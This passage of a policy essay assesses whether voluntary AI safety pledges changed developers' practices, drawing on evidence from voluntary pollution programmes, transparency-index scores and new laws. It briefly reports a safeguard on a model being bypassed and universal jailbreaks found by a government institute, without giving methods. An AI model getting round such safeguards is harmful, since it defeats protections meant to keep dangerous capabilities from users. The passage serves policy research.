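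Participants also have an interest in the scheme's reputation. In July 2026 Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, praised it in a post on the OECD's blog titled *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Salesforce had helped shape the new version, and a company that hopes reporting will attract customers has little reason to say the reports are uninformative.

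Participants were much less keen on comparing the reports. When Ema and colleagues showed them a sample ranking at a meeting in June 2025, some objected strongly. They argued, reasonably, that a ranking might penalize the companies that were most candid about their problems and drive others away. Ema and colleagues agreed, and warned that companies would start writing to score well. But if readers have no way to tell a good report from a poor one, a company with thorough testing gains little by describing it in detail.

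Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state how their practices have changed over time, whether because of the questionnaire or for other reasons, and say which parts of their reports an outsider has audited. Such answers, if dated, would help researchers estimate the pledge's effect.

### Asking signatories to account for a pledge

Companies choose whether to file a Hiroshima report. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, instead put questions to companies itself. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 27 technology companies had signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight commitments, which included assessing models for election-related risks and being open with the public about their efforts.

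Signatories had three chances to report on their progress, as the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) describes.

| Who asked | When | Signatories that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee | May 2024 | 85% |
| The accord's own website | For publication in September 2024 | Fewer than half |
| The Brennan Center | December 2024 | 12 of 27 (44%) |

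Across the three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Only six signatories answered every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

The senator's much higher response rate suggests that companies are more willing to answer questions about a pledge from someone who can write laws or call hearings. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the Brennan Center wrote on 18 December, shortly before the holidays, and some companies may have felt they had already answered. But the accord's own website also did poorly, even though the signatories had promised openness.

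Many of the answers lacked detail. X wrote that its "safety teams remain alert" to attempts to manipulate the platform, but described no specific measures. The Brennan Center accepted every claim without verifying it, because the accord had no agreed measures of progress and no way for outsiders to audit it. Its ratings therefore measure only how fully companies described their efforts.

The Brennan Center also asked companies about the White House commitments they had signed, and published the correspondence. Replying for Amazon, Schrantz (2025) wrote that the company had done "extensive in-house testing across a range of threat domains" on its Nova models and had worked with specialist firms on red-teaming for weapons risks and deception, but gave no results. Google cited its signing of the Seoul commitments as evidence that it was keeping its White House promise to share information.

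Google also listed a new red team for harmful content among the steps it had taken since autumn 2023. The commitments may have prompted this change, but Google did not say whether they had. The Brennan Center had asked only what companies had done to align with their commitments, not what they would have done without them.

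## Studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

AI companies' accounts rarely show what they would have done without a pledge. Economists have studied that question in other industries for decades, mostly in programmes to reduce pollution, where the data are much better. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical they release, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds of members with firms that never joined, in some cases using data from before the programme began.

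### Why firms join

Economists and management researchers offer several explanations for why firms adopt voluntary codes. These explanations lead to different predictions about which firms will sign a code and which will comply with it.

| Reason to join | Who should sign | Who should follow through |
|---|---|---|
| To forestall a law | Firms most exposed to new regulation | Signatories, for as long as the threat is credible |
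| To reassure customers and investors | Large firms with well-known names | Firms whose conduct outsiders can check |
| To learn from other members | Firms that are behind the best practice | Firms for which the better practice also saves money |
| To shelter behind the group's good name | Firms with poor records | Few, unless there are audits or penalties |

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms can avoid a stricter law by voluntarily cutting pollution. Citizens who want a new law have to spend time and money campaigning for it. If firms clean up a little in advance, the remaining pollution may not be worth campaigning about. The model predicts that firms will do more when the political threat grows. Maxwell and his colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a measure of that threat, and found that firms released smaller amounts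 of toxic waste where membership increased.

Reputation matters most when the public judges an industry as a whole. In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. A company as large as DuPont therefore had reason to raise standards across the industry, even if smaller firms contributed little.

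But a shared reputation also encourages free-riding, in which firms benefit from others' efforts without contributing. A firm with a poor record can join to look like the others, and a member can do the paperwork but skip the expensive changes. Membership may even protect a firm after an accident, because the firm can say that it followed accepted practice.

### 33/50: most companies kept their pledges

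The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its 33/50 programme in February 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies set their own targets. They received publicity and certificates for taking part and faced no penalty for dropping out.

About 1,300 companies joined the programme, or 13% of those eligible, but they accounted for more than 60% of the releases. EPA (1999) reported that the programme met its own target of halving releases in 1994, a year early. The agency could check the pledges of 779 companies against 1988 figures, and 593 of these companies met or exceeded their pledges.

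Compliance was therefore high, at 76%, but the effect of the pledge is much harder to find. Those 779 companies had promised to cut 370 million pounds, and they had cut 164 million (44%) of that by 1990, before the EPA invited anyone to join. The next table shows the EPA's figures for all participants and non-participants, and the average yearly falls calculated from them.

| | Releases in 1988 (million pounds) | 1990 | 1995 | Yearly fall before the programme | Yearly fall during the programme |
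|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 935 | 743 | 338 | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Non-participants | 562 | 522 | 335 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Participants cut their releases by 64% between 1988 and 1995, and non-participants by 40%. This difference is weak evidence that the programme worked, because participants were already cutting three times as fast as non-participants before it existed, which suggests selection. Once the programme began, both groups cut faster, but the rate rose slightly more among non-participants (4.9 percentage points) than among participants (3.8).

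This is a crude test, with only two years of data from before the programme. It also assumes that 33/50 had no influence on companies that stayed out, but EPA officials believed it had prompted some of them to act.

The argument about timing began while the programme was still running. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, calculated in *Toxic Substances* (1994) that about 40% of the reductions reported up to 1992 had happened before the programme started, and that non-participants had made about 26%, though the two shares overlap. The EPA replied, in a companion GAO report also called *Toxic Substances* (1994), that it had counted reductions from 1988 because that was the most recent year with accurate data and because it wanted to recognise what companies had already done. Later cuts lowered the share that came before the programme. In the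 EPA's final figures, 28% of the fall between 1988 and 1995 came before 1991.

The Montreal Protocol also contributed to the decline. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned their production from 1996 under the treaty, so companies would have had to stop using them anyway. But the treaty does not explain the whole decline, because releases of the other 15 chemicals also fell by 50%. Between 1990 and 1995, releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell by 47%, compared with only 25% for toxic chemicals outside the programme. This is probably the best simple evidence in the programme's favour.

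Economists who analysed the same programme with better methods still disagree. Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that participants had cut emissions more than non-participants, according to EPA (2016), a working paper that reviews this research. Vidovic and Khanna replied in 2007 that this effect disappeared once they accounted for trends that affected all firms, as Innes and Sam (2008) note.

The later dispute is about which plants to compare. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 plants whose 197 parent companies had all joined. Plants that had made their own commitments did not cut their releases by more than plants that had not. This design removes many differences between companies, but it would miss the programme's effect if companies ordered cuts at all their plants after joining, because both groups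 would improve together. Bi and Khanna (2012) also used plants' own commitments but included plants whose parent companies had never joined, and they found that the programme reduced releases.

### Responsible Care: members did no better

The chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the Bhopal disaster and the public anger that followed, and required every member to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but left each firm to set its own targets, much as the Seoul commitments let AI developers set their own risk thresholds. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm but had never done so by the time of the first major study.

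In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level they expected for its size and line of business.

The firms that joined were larger, more focused on chemicals and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name. The firms that joined also polluted more than similar firms. These findings are consistent with both explanations, that firms joined to protect their reputations and that they joined to shelter poor performance from scrutiny.

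Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though this test depends on the few firms that joined late or left early. Members did not improve faster in either comparison. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so someone who looked only at members would have seen steady progress and might have credited the code.

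Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn outside attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's total benefit.

### How one study corrected for selection

Members of Responsible Care owned bigger and dirtier plants, so simply comparing them with non-members mixes the effect of joining with the reasons for joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, which affect how likely a firm is to join but influence the outcome only through joining.

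Their method relies on the fact that firms join as a whole, while pollution varies from plant to plant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study, gives Dow Chemical as an example. Suppose that local regulators put pressure on Dow's plant in New Jersey. Dow now has more reason to join Responsible Care, and if it does, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The Louisiana plant has joined for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. The analysis then has two steps:

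1. Estimate how likely each plant is to belong to the programme from the circumstances of the same firm's other plants, such as the rules and neighbourhoods they face.
2. Check whether the part of membership that comes from those circumstances goes with higher or lower pollution at the plant itself.

For firms with a single plant, the researchers used other instruments, including whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

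In the earlier version, members' plants appeared to pollute roughly 20% more per employee than other plants, but the correction reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent harm was therefore due to the kind of firm that joined.

The published version covers more plants (3,278, owned by 1,759 firms, from 1988 to 2001), and its findings are harsher. Members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme, at a time when average pollution was falling by 4% a year. Because the two versions differ so much, it is less certain that Responsible Care made pollution worse than that it did not help.

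The method fails if a firm's plants learn from one another. For example, Dow might develop a cleaner process in New Jersey and then use it in Louisiana. But such learning would probably make Responsible Care look more effective than it was, so it is unlikely to explain the poor result.

By contrast, the same two economists found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66. Even this smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

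One possible reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a code works better when it covers things firms already have reason to do, and a single verdict on a voluntary programme can be misleading. An AI pledge could similarly improve a developer's security, which protects its own assets, but do little for its public reporting.

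### ISO 14001 and outside audits

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. It sets no limit on pollution, but a site must pass an outside audit to be certified. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, compared certified and uncertified sites among more than 3,000 that the US Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified sites cut their emissions by more, even after the researchers allowed for each site's record and the possibility that cleaner sites were more likely to seek certification. In a companion study of nearly 3,700 sites (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), they found that certified sites also obeyed the law better than they would have without certification.

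*Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (2020) lists several studies that cast doubt on the benefits of environmental management systems, including one by King, Lenox and a colleague. It also points out that most sites with a management system never have an outsider certify it, so studies that combine certified and uncertified systems may be measuring different things.

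### Audits, targets and the threat of law

| Programme | Numerical target | Outside check | Penalty | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | National target; firms chose their own | None, though the law required emissions reports | None | Pledges mostly kept; effect disputed |
| Responsible Care, in its early years | None | None | Expulsion, never used | No benefit for pollution; fewer accidents |
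| ISO 14001 | None | Audit for certification | Weak | Lower emissions in the main study; others doubtful |
| Nuclear industry's safety institute | Not emissions-based | Industry inspectors, with a regulator behind them | Regulator can close a plant | Safer plants, according to a case study |

Audits have the most support. The contrast between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care suggests that audits matter, though the two programmes differ in many other ways. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, so the chemical industry seems to have reached the same conclusion. Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation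 to discipline members.

Numerical targets matter less to whether a programme works. Researchers still disagree about whether the 33/50 programme worked, although it had clear targets. The targets made compliance easy to check, but a target that counts earlier progress can give firms credit for what they have already done.

The threat of legislation can change what firms do without leading them to join voluntary programmes. Maxwell and colleagues found that political pressure reduced toxic releases. Yet Vidovic and Khanna describe earlier work by Bi and Khanna, which found that plants in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were less likely to join 33/50. One explanation is that firms under close scrutiny fear accusations of greenwashing. Governments may also turn to voluntary agreements when the threat of legislation is weak. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and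 Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) argues that such agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax.

Stricter terms can also deter companies from joining. Another EPA scheme of the early 1990s offered factories six extra years to meet new air pollution standards if they first proved they had cut emissions by at least 90%. By September 1994 it had only 40 active applications, fewer than 10% of eligible sites by the EPA's estimate. Industry representatives told GAO that the reward did not justify the cost of documenting past emissions, among other complaints. The much looser 33/50 programme had attracted about 1,200 companies by then.

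### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI has no standard unit comparable to pounds of benzene released, and each scorecard for developers measures something different. Even measurements in pounds can mislead when reporting rules change. In 1989 the EPA changed how factories reported ammonium sulfate, and the reporting change alone cut reported toxic releases by about 400 million pounds, more than 27% of the total reduction reported from 1988 to 1991 across all chemicals in the national inventory. Changing the indicators in AI transparency scores can similarly raise or lower the scores when developers' practices stay the same.

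A bigger difference is that factories had to report their emissions whether or not they joined a programme. With AI, the disclosures that researchers would use to judge a pledge are often part of the voluntary commitment itself.

Voluntary climate programmes have the same weakness. Vidovic and Khanna cite Kim and Lyon's finding that companies selectively reported their greenhouse gas reductions to the US government, and that the reported reductions may have been mere greenwash. King and Lenox, who had some of the best industrial data in the world, warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

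The small number of AI companies is also a problem. Twenty developers signed the Seoul commitments and few frontier developers stayed out, while the published study of Responsible Care covered 1,759 firms. A developer also does not own dozens of plants under different local pressures, so researchers have no obvious way to copy the method that uses Dow's other plants.

Dirtier chemical firms tended to join Responsible Care, which made the programme look less effective than it was. The early AI signatories probably already tested and disclosed more than other developers, so a simple comparison would probably make the pledges look more effective than they are. Researchers therefore cannot apply the size of an effect in the chemical industry to AI.

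The American nuclear industry is the closest match to AI in structure, with few operators, who all fear an accident at any one company. Its safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants itself. Twice it passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

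However, the evidence is a case study with no comparison group of non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm joins such a programme at the same time, which makes its effect difficult to identify. The nuclear operators also faced less competition than AI developers do, because of regulation. They knew that the commission could close a plant, whereas the American government cannot block the release of a model under its review scheme of June 2026.

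## Separating the effect of pledges from law, competition and other pressures

Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without an AI pledge, so researchers measuring the pledge's effect need something to compare against. They can use the same developer before it signed, a similar developer that never signed, or practices the pledge did not mention.

No published study of AI pledges appears to use a comparison group. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments, and scored them once. All twelve developers in Zhu's study of framework revisions have joined the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later. Rough tests are still possible with data collected for other purposes.

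### When the frameworks appeared

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 asked developers for a safety framework by February 2025. This deadline makes frameworks the best evidence for judging the commitments' effect from timing. A framework published well before the Seoul summit cannot be a result of the commitments. A cluster of frameworks just before the deadline would suggest that the commitments influenced developers.

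| Developer | First framework | Joined the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | May 2024 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, four days before the summit | May 2024 |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | May 2024 |
| Magic | July 2024 | On the list by February 2025 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | May 2024 |
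| Nvidia | February 2025 | On the list by February 2025 |

Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*, eight months before the summit. OpenAI published its first version five months before the summit. Google DeepMind's case is less certain because it published so close to the summit that it presumably knew what it was about to sign, and it could already have been acting on that commitment.

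Seven of the nine later frameworks came out in February 2025, the month of the deadline. If seven companies had each picked one of the nine months after the summit at random, the chance of all seven picking the last would be about 1 in 4.8 million. Companies watch one another, so their choices were not independent, but coincidence is still not a plausible explanation. Approaching legislation does not explain the timing well either. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, that September, but neither event gave companies a reason to publish in February.

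The cluster of publications around the Seoul deadline is good evidence that the deadline affected when companies published, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have published nothing. EU rules gave large developers a reason to write a framework from August 2025, and a California law required one from January 2026. For a company such as Microsoft or Amazon, the deadline may have brought publication forward by six to eleven months. A smaller developer that neither law covers might not have published a framework without it.

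Companies also found it easier to publish on time than to include everything they had promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in Naver's, Cohere's or Nvidia's, all written after the summit. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded in the month of the deadline that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

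### xAI's two deadlines

xAI published its draft on 10 February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit, and set itself a deadline of 10 May for a final version. It missed that date, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The next version in Zhu's collection dates from August, about three months late.

xAI was more punctual with a legal deadline. It dated its next revision 30 December, two days before California's law took effect, and wrote in the second paragraph that the framework "complies with" that law (xAI, 2025). The revision also uses the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. xAI's earlier framework had set it at 100 deaths.

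xAI produced a draft in response to an international deadline, missed a deadline it had set itself, and revised its framework on time when a law required it. This comparison somewhat overstates the law's effect, because by December xAI already had a finished framework and only had to amend it. Zhu counted nine material changes in that revision, compared with 34 in the previous one.

### Signatories against non-signatories

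Economists often compare two groups over time with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the average score of the signatories changed and subtract the change among companies that did not sign:

estimated effect = (S₂ − S₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

S₁ and S₂ are the signatories' average scores before and after the pledge, and C₁ and C₂ are those of the comparison group. Subtracting the comparison group's change from the signatories' change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as stricter scoring. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had signed.

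The Foundation Model Transparency Index can serve as a worked example because its 2024 edition came out in the same month as the Seoul summit, and its researchers gathered the reports for the next edition a year later. Nine companies have scores in both editions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI signed at Seoul, while AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, and Writer, an American one, did not. Neither of those two is among the White House signatories, on AGORA's copy of the Seoul list, or among the four later additions.

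| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Seoul signatories | 52.4 | 43.6 | −8.9 |
| AI21 Labs and Writer | 65.5 | 69.0 | +3.5 |
| Estimated effect | | | −12.4 |

This estimate is unreliable because it changes substantially when one or two companies are left out. Taken literally, it would mean that signing at Seoul made companies 12 points less transparent.

| Companies left out | Estimated effect |
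|---|---|
| None | −12.4 |
| Writer | +0.1 |
| AI21 Labs | −24.9 |
| IBM | −19.0 |
| Mistral | −7.7 |
| Anthropic and Mistral, whose 2025 reports the researchers wrote | −7.5 |

The estimated effect vanishes when AI21 Labs is the only comparison company and doubles when Writer is. Another check is to repeat the calculation with each possible pair of the nine companies treated as the non-signatories. Of the 36 pairs, 20 give an estimate at least as far from zero as the real one, so a researcher might easily find a gap of 12 points after labelling companies at random.

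This comparison has other problems besides the small number of companies. Wan and colleagues kept just nine of the 100 indicators unchanged between the two editions. The subtraction corrects for this only if the new indicators were equally hard for both groups, and they probably were not. AI21 Labs and Writer sell to businesses, which ask about training data and costs, and many of the new indicators cover those subjects. In addition, every signatory except Mistral was already under a pledge, the White House commitments, when its "before" score was measured.

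Better comparison companies are hard to find. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they have no index scores from 2024, and they had made their own pledge by the 2025 edition. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2024 they and 15 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which include red-teaming and safety assessments before release. Comparing Alibaba and DeepSeek with Seoul signatories would therefore compare two groups that had both made pledges. Chinese regulations had also required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023.

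Comparing companies within a single year is no more helpful. In the 2025 index, the eight Seoul signatories averaged 39.9 and the five other companies averaged 42.0. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including xAI, which signed only part of it, averaged 11.2 points higher than those that did not. Without IBM's score of 95, that gap shrinks to about 4 points.

### Practices the pledges named and practices they left out

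If a pledge works, the practices it names should change more than similar practices it omits. Researchers can make this comparison within a single company, which controls for causes that affect everything the company does, such as rapid hiring or a general turn towards secrecy.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the White House commitments did not cover how a company should decide whether to make a model's weights public. The commitments also did not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. They asked for ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, but not text.

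Some changes after July 2023 are consistent with an effect of the pledges, such as the spread of system cards that cover weapons and cyberattacks, which the commitments name. But developers also quickly changed their rules for releasing models, which the commitments did not cover. Two months after signing, Anthropic published a framework that tied a model's release to its test results, and OpenAI followed three months later. Because both practices changed within months, a shared cause is more likely, such as growing concern among staff about what the next models could do.

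Disclosure about the security of model weights appears to have increased, but the pledge may not be the reason. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing on this commitment by the end of 2024. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how they guard against theft. Wan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that some companies disclosed the information because they were asked to for the index. The two groups of companies also overlap only in part, so the figures are not directly comparable.

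Changes in the index's section scores suggest the opposite. The "model" section, which includes indicators on risks, tests and safeguards, is closer to the pledges than the "upstream" section on data, computing power and costs, which the pledges barely mention. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 13 points in the model section and 8 upstream, while IBM gained 6 points in the model section and 12 upstream. Both companies' scores therefore changed less favorably in the section closer to the pledges, although changes to the indicators also affect this comparison.

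The Seoul text provides slightly more favourable evidence of an effect. It calls for thresholds and for a promise to stop if risks stay too high. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Seven frameworks commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, which the Seoul text does not specifically call for. The measures it does call for are more common, as expected if the pledge had an effect, but only by one or two companies.

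This test also has a weakness, because governments chose practices that leading companies were already starting to adopt. Those practices might have spread faster than others even without a pledge.

### Laws with dates of their own

Binding rules are the strongest rival explanation for anything that developers changed from the second half of 2025.

| Rule | Dates | What it requires of large developers |
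|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; penalties from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; summarise training data in public |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act: a safety framework for the EU's AI Office, and incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report the most urgent incidents within 24 hours |
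| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed by July 2026 | Annual audit by an independent outsider |

The EU code has features of both a pledge and a law. A company may decline to sign it, as Meta did, but then has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They also have to send each update of their framework to the AI Office within five business days. None of the international pledges has comparable deadlines.

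A federal order makes the effect of the White House commitments harder to isolate. In October 2023, three months after the first companies signed, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. For most of the period that Wang and colleagues scored, the signatories were subject to both a voluntary commitment and a federal order on red-teaming.

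Developers' documents contain direct signs of the newer laws. Wan and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, and manipulation is one of the four risks the EU code covers. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and Zhu found that it follows California's wording on revisions almost verbatim. According to Hersey, companies that reported under the Hiroshima process stressed EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. There are few comparable signs of the pledges. A phrase that appears only in a statute is good evidence of where a passage came from, but much of the Seoul text repeats what companies had already written, so shared wording is weaker evidence of its influence.

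The laws' effects are uneven, however. California's law requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. Zhu compared revisions made before and after 1 January 2026 and found that the later ones were no more candid.

| | Before the law took effect | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions with a company account | 3 | 5 |
| Material changes that the account did not fully identify | 60% | 67% |
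| Changes to existing promises that weakened them | 78% | 72% |

Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. One worry about turning pledges into law is that companies might respond by promising less. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The share of weakenings did not rise after the law took effect (last row), which is mildly reassuring.

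Companies may also ignore a law. In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, The Midas Project argued that xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, might have broken California's law by releasing Grok 4.5 without the required transparency report. The company had released Grok 3 and Grok 4 without system cards when only pledges applied.

The cluster of frameworks published in February 2025 came before any of these legal duties, which helps to separate the effect of pledges from that of law. Timing does not help with the incident reports of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic began their run of public disclosures that July, when the Californian law was in force and the EU's penalties were weeks away. These rules mostly require reports to authorities, not to the public, but a company that has to tell a regulator about an accident has less to gain by hiding it from everyone else.

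### Government pressure on releases

In summer 2026 the US government directly influenced two major releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government barred people who were not US citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a way round the safeguards that stopped the model from searching for security flaws. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then worked with officials on a system to detect attempts to bypass the safeguards, and the model returned on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

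On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it to the public on 9 July. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model before release and found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, "within hours". OpenAI said it had fixed them before the public got access. The delay may have given engineers time to fix the jailbreaks, but the institute could have found them without it.

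In both cases, developers changed a release or its safeguards within weeks, and according to the record they did so because the government demanded it. There is no comparably clear example of a pledge having this effect. The White House had set up its voluntary review window ten days before the ban on Fable 5, but the scheme gave officials no power to block a model. The extra caution of June and July came from the ban and the request that followed, rather than from the review scheme.

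The two interventions also make later comparisons unreliable. Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks in its models and to work with the government on future releases. Any improvement in cybersecurity testing since June 2026 could be due to that agreement, fear of another ban, or the accord both companies signed in September.

### Customers and courts

Business customers may explain more of the variation in disclosure than pledges do. In the 2025 transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of companies that serve both businesses and consumers. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer tested the model.

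The four business-focused companies also scored higher on risks, a subject that pledges cover. They earned an average of 60% of the points on the five risk indicators, against 23% for the seven mixed companies. Two of the four had signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. But selling to businesses does not guarantee openness, since Amazon, with 39 points overall, scored below Anthropic and Google.

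Lawsuits mostly discourage disclosure. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for using their work as training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A developer that lists its data sources may give future claimants evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that this risk helps explain why training data is among the subjects companies are least open about.

Every company in the index publishes its terms of use, which set out who is liable for what and can help a developer defend itself. Fear of liability could also make a company test more thoroughly while publishing less about it. A researcher who relied on public documents would then record a decline in safety work when it had increased.

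### Competition

The direct evidence that competition has shortened testing comes mainly from journalism. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days for some models. People familiar with the process blamed the pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true. An automated test may take an hour where a team once took a week, so a shorter schedule does not prove that a company tested less, but it does leave less time to investigate a surprising result or fix a fault.

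Developers do not routinely publish when they began testing a model, how many hours the testing took, or when they decided to release it. Without a public record of this information, outsiders cannot check whether testing gets shorter when a rival is about to launch.

Evidence is easier to find in the text of safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues observe that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. These clauses show that companies want the freedom to respond to rivals, but they aren't evidence that any company has yet cut a test because of a rival.

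Competition can also encourage selective disclosure. It gives developers a reason to publish results that help sell a model, such as capability scores, and to withhold details that would help others copy it, such as computing power. Whether they publish safety test results can depend on how flattering the results are.

Leading companies also seem to match one another's disclosures. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 index ranked fourth to eighth of the 13 companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a poor ranking but gain little from a very good one. They know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures. If one company improves because of a pledge and its rivals copy it, including those that did not sign, a comparison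 between signatories and other companies will miss most of the pledge's effect.

In September 2026 several developers asked for rules that would also apply to their rivals. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require developers to admit outside evaluators into their development process. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release, and Elon Musk proposed that competitors test each other's models. This is some evidence that these companies think testing can put them at a competitive disadvantage. But supporting a bill requires little of a company, and large developers may also welcome rules that are harder for small ones to meet.

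### Pledges as templates for law

Pledges may have changed developers' conduct indirectly, by shaping later rules. METR introduced the idea of a framework built on capability thresholds in 2023, and Anthropic piloted it that September. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to write such a framework. The EU code, California's law and New York's law then adopted the same basic design.

METR prints the legal texts beside extracts from company frameworks, and the two are clearly similar. California requires a framework to describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU code calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the company's model has not yet reached. If the Seoul pledge helped make this design standard, some of the effect that appears to come from the law is due to the pledge.

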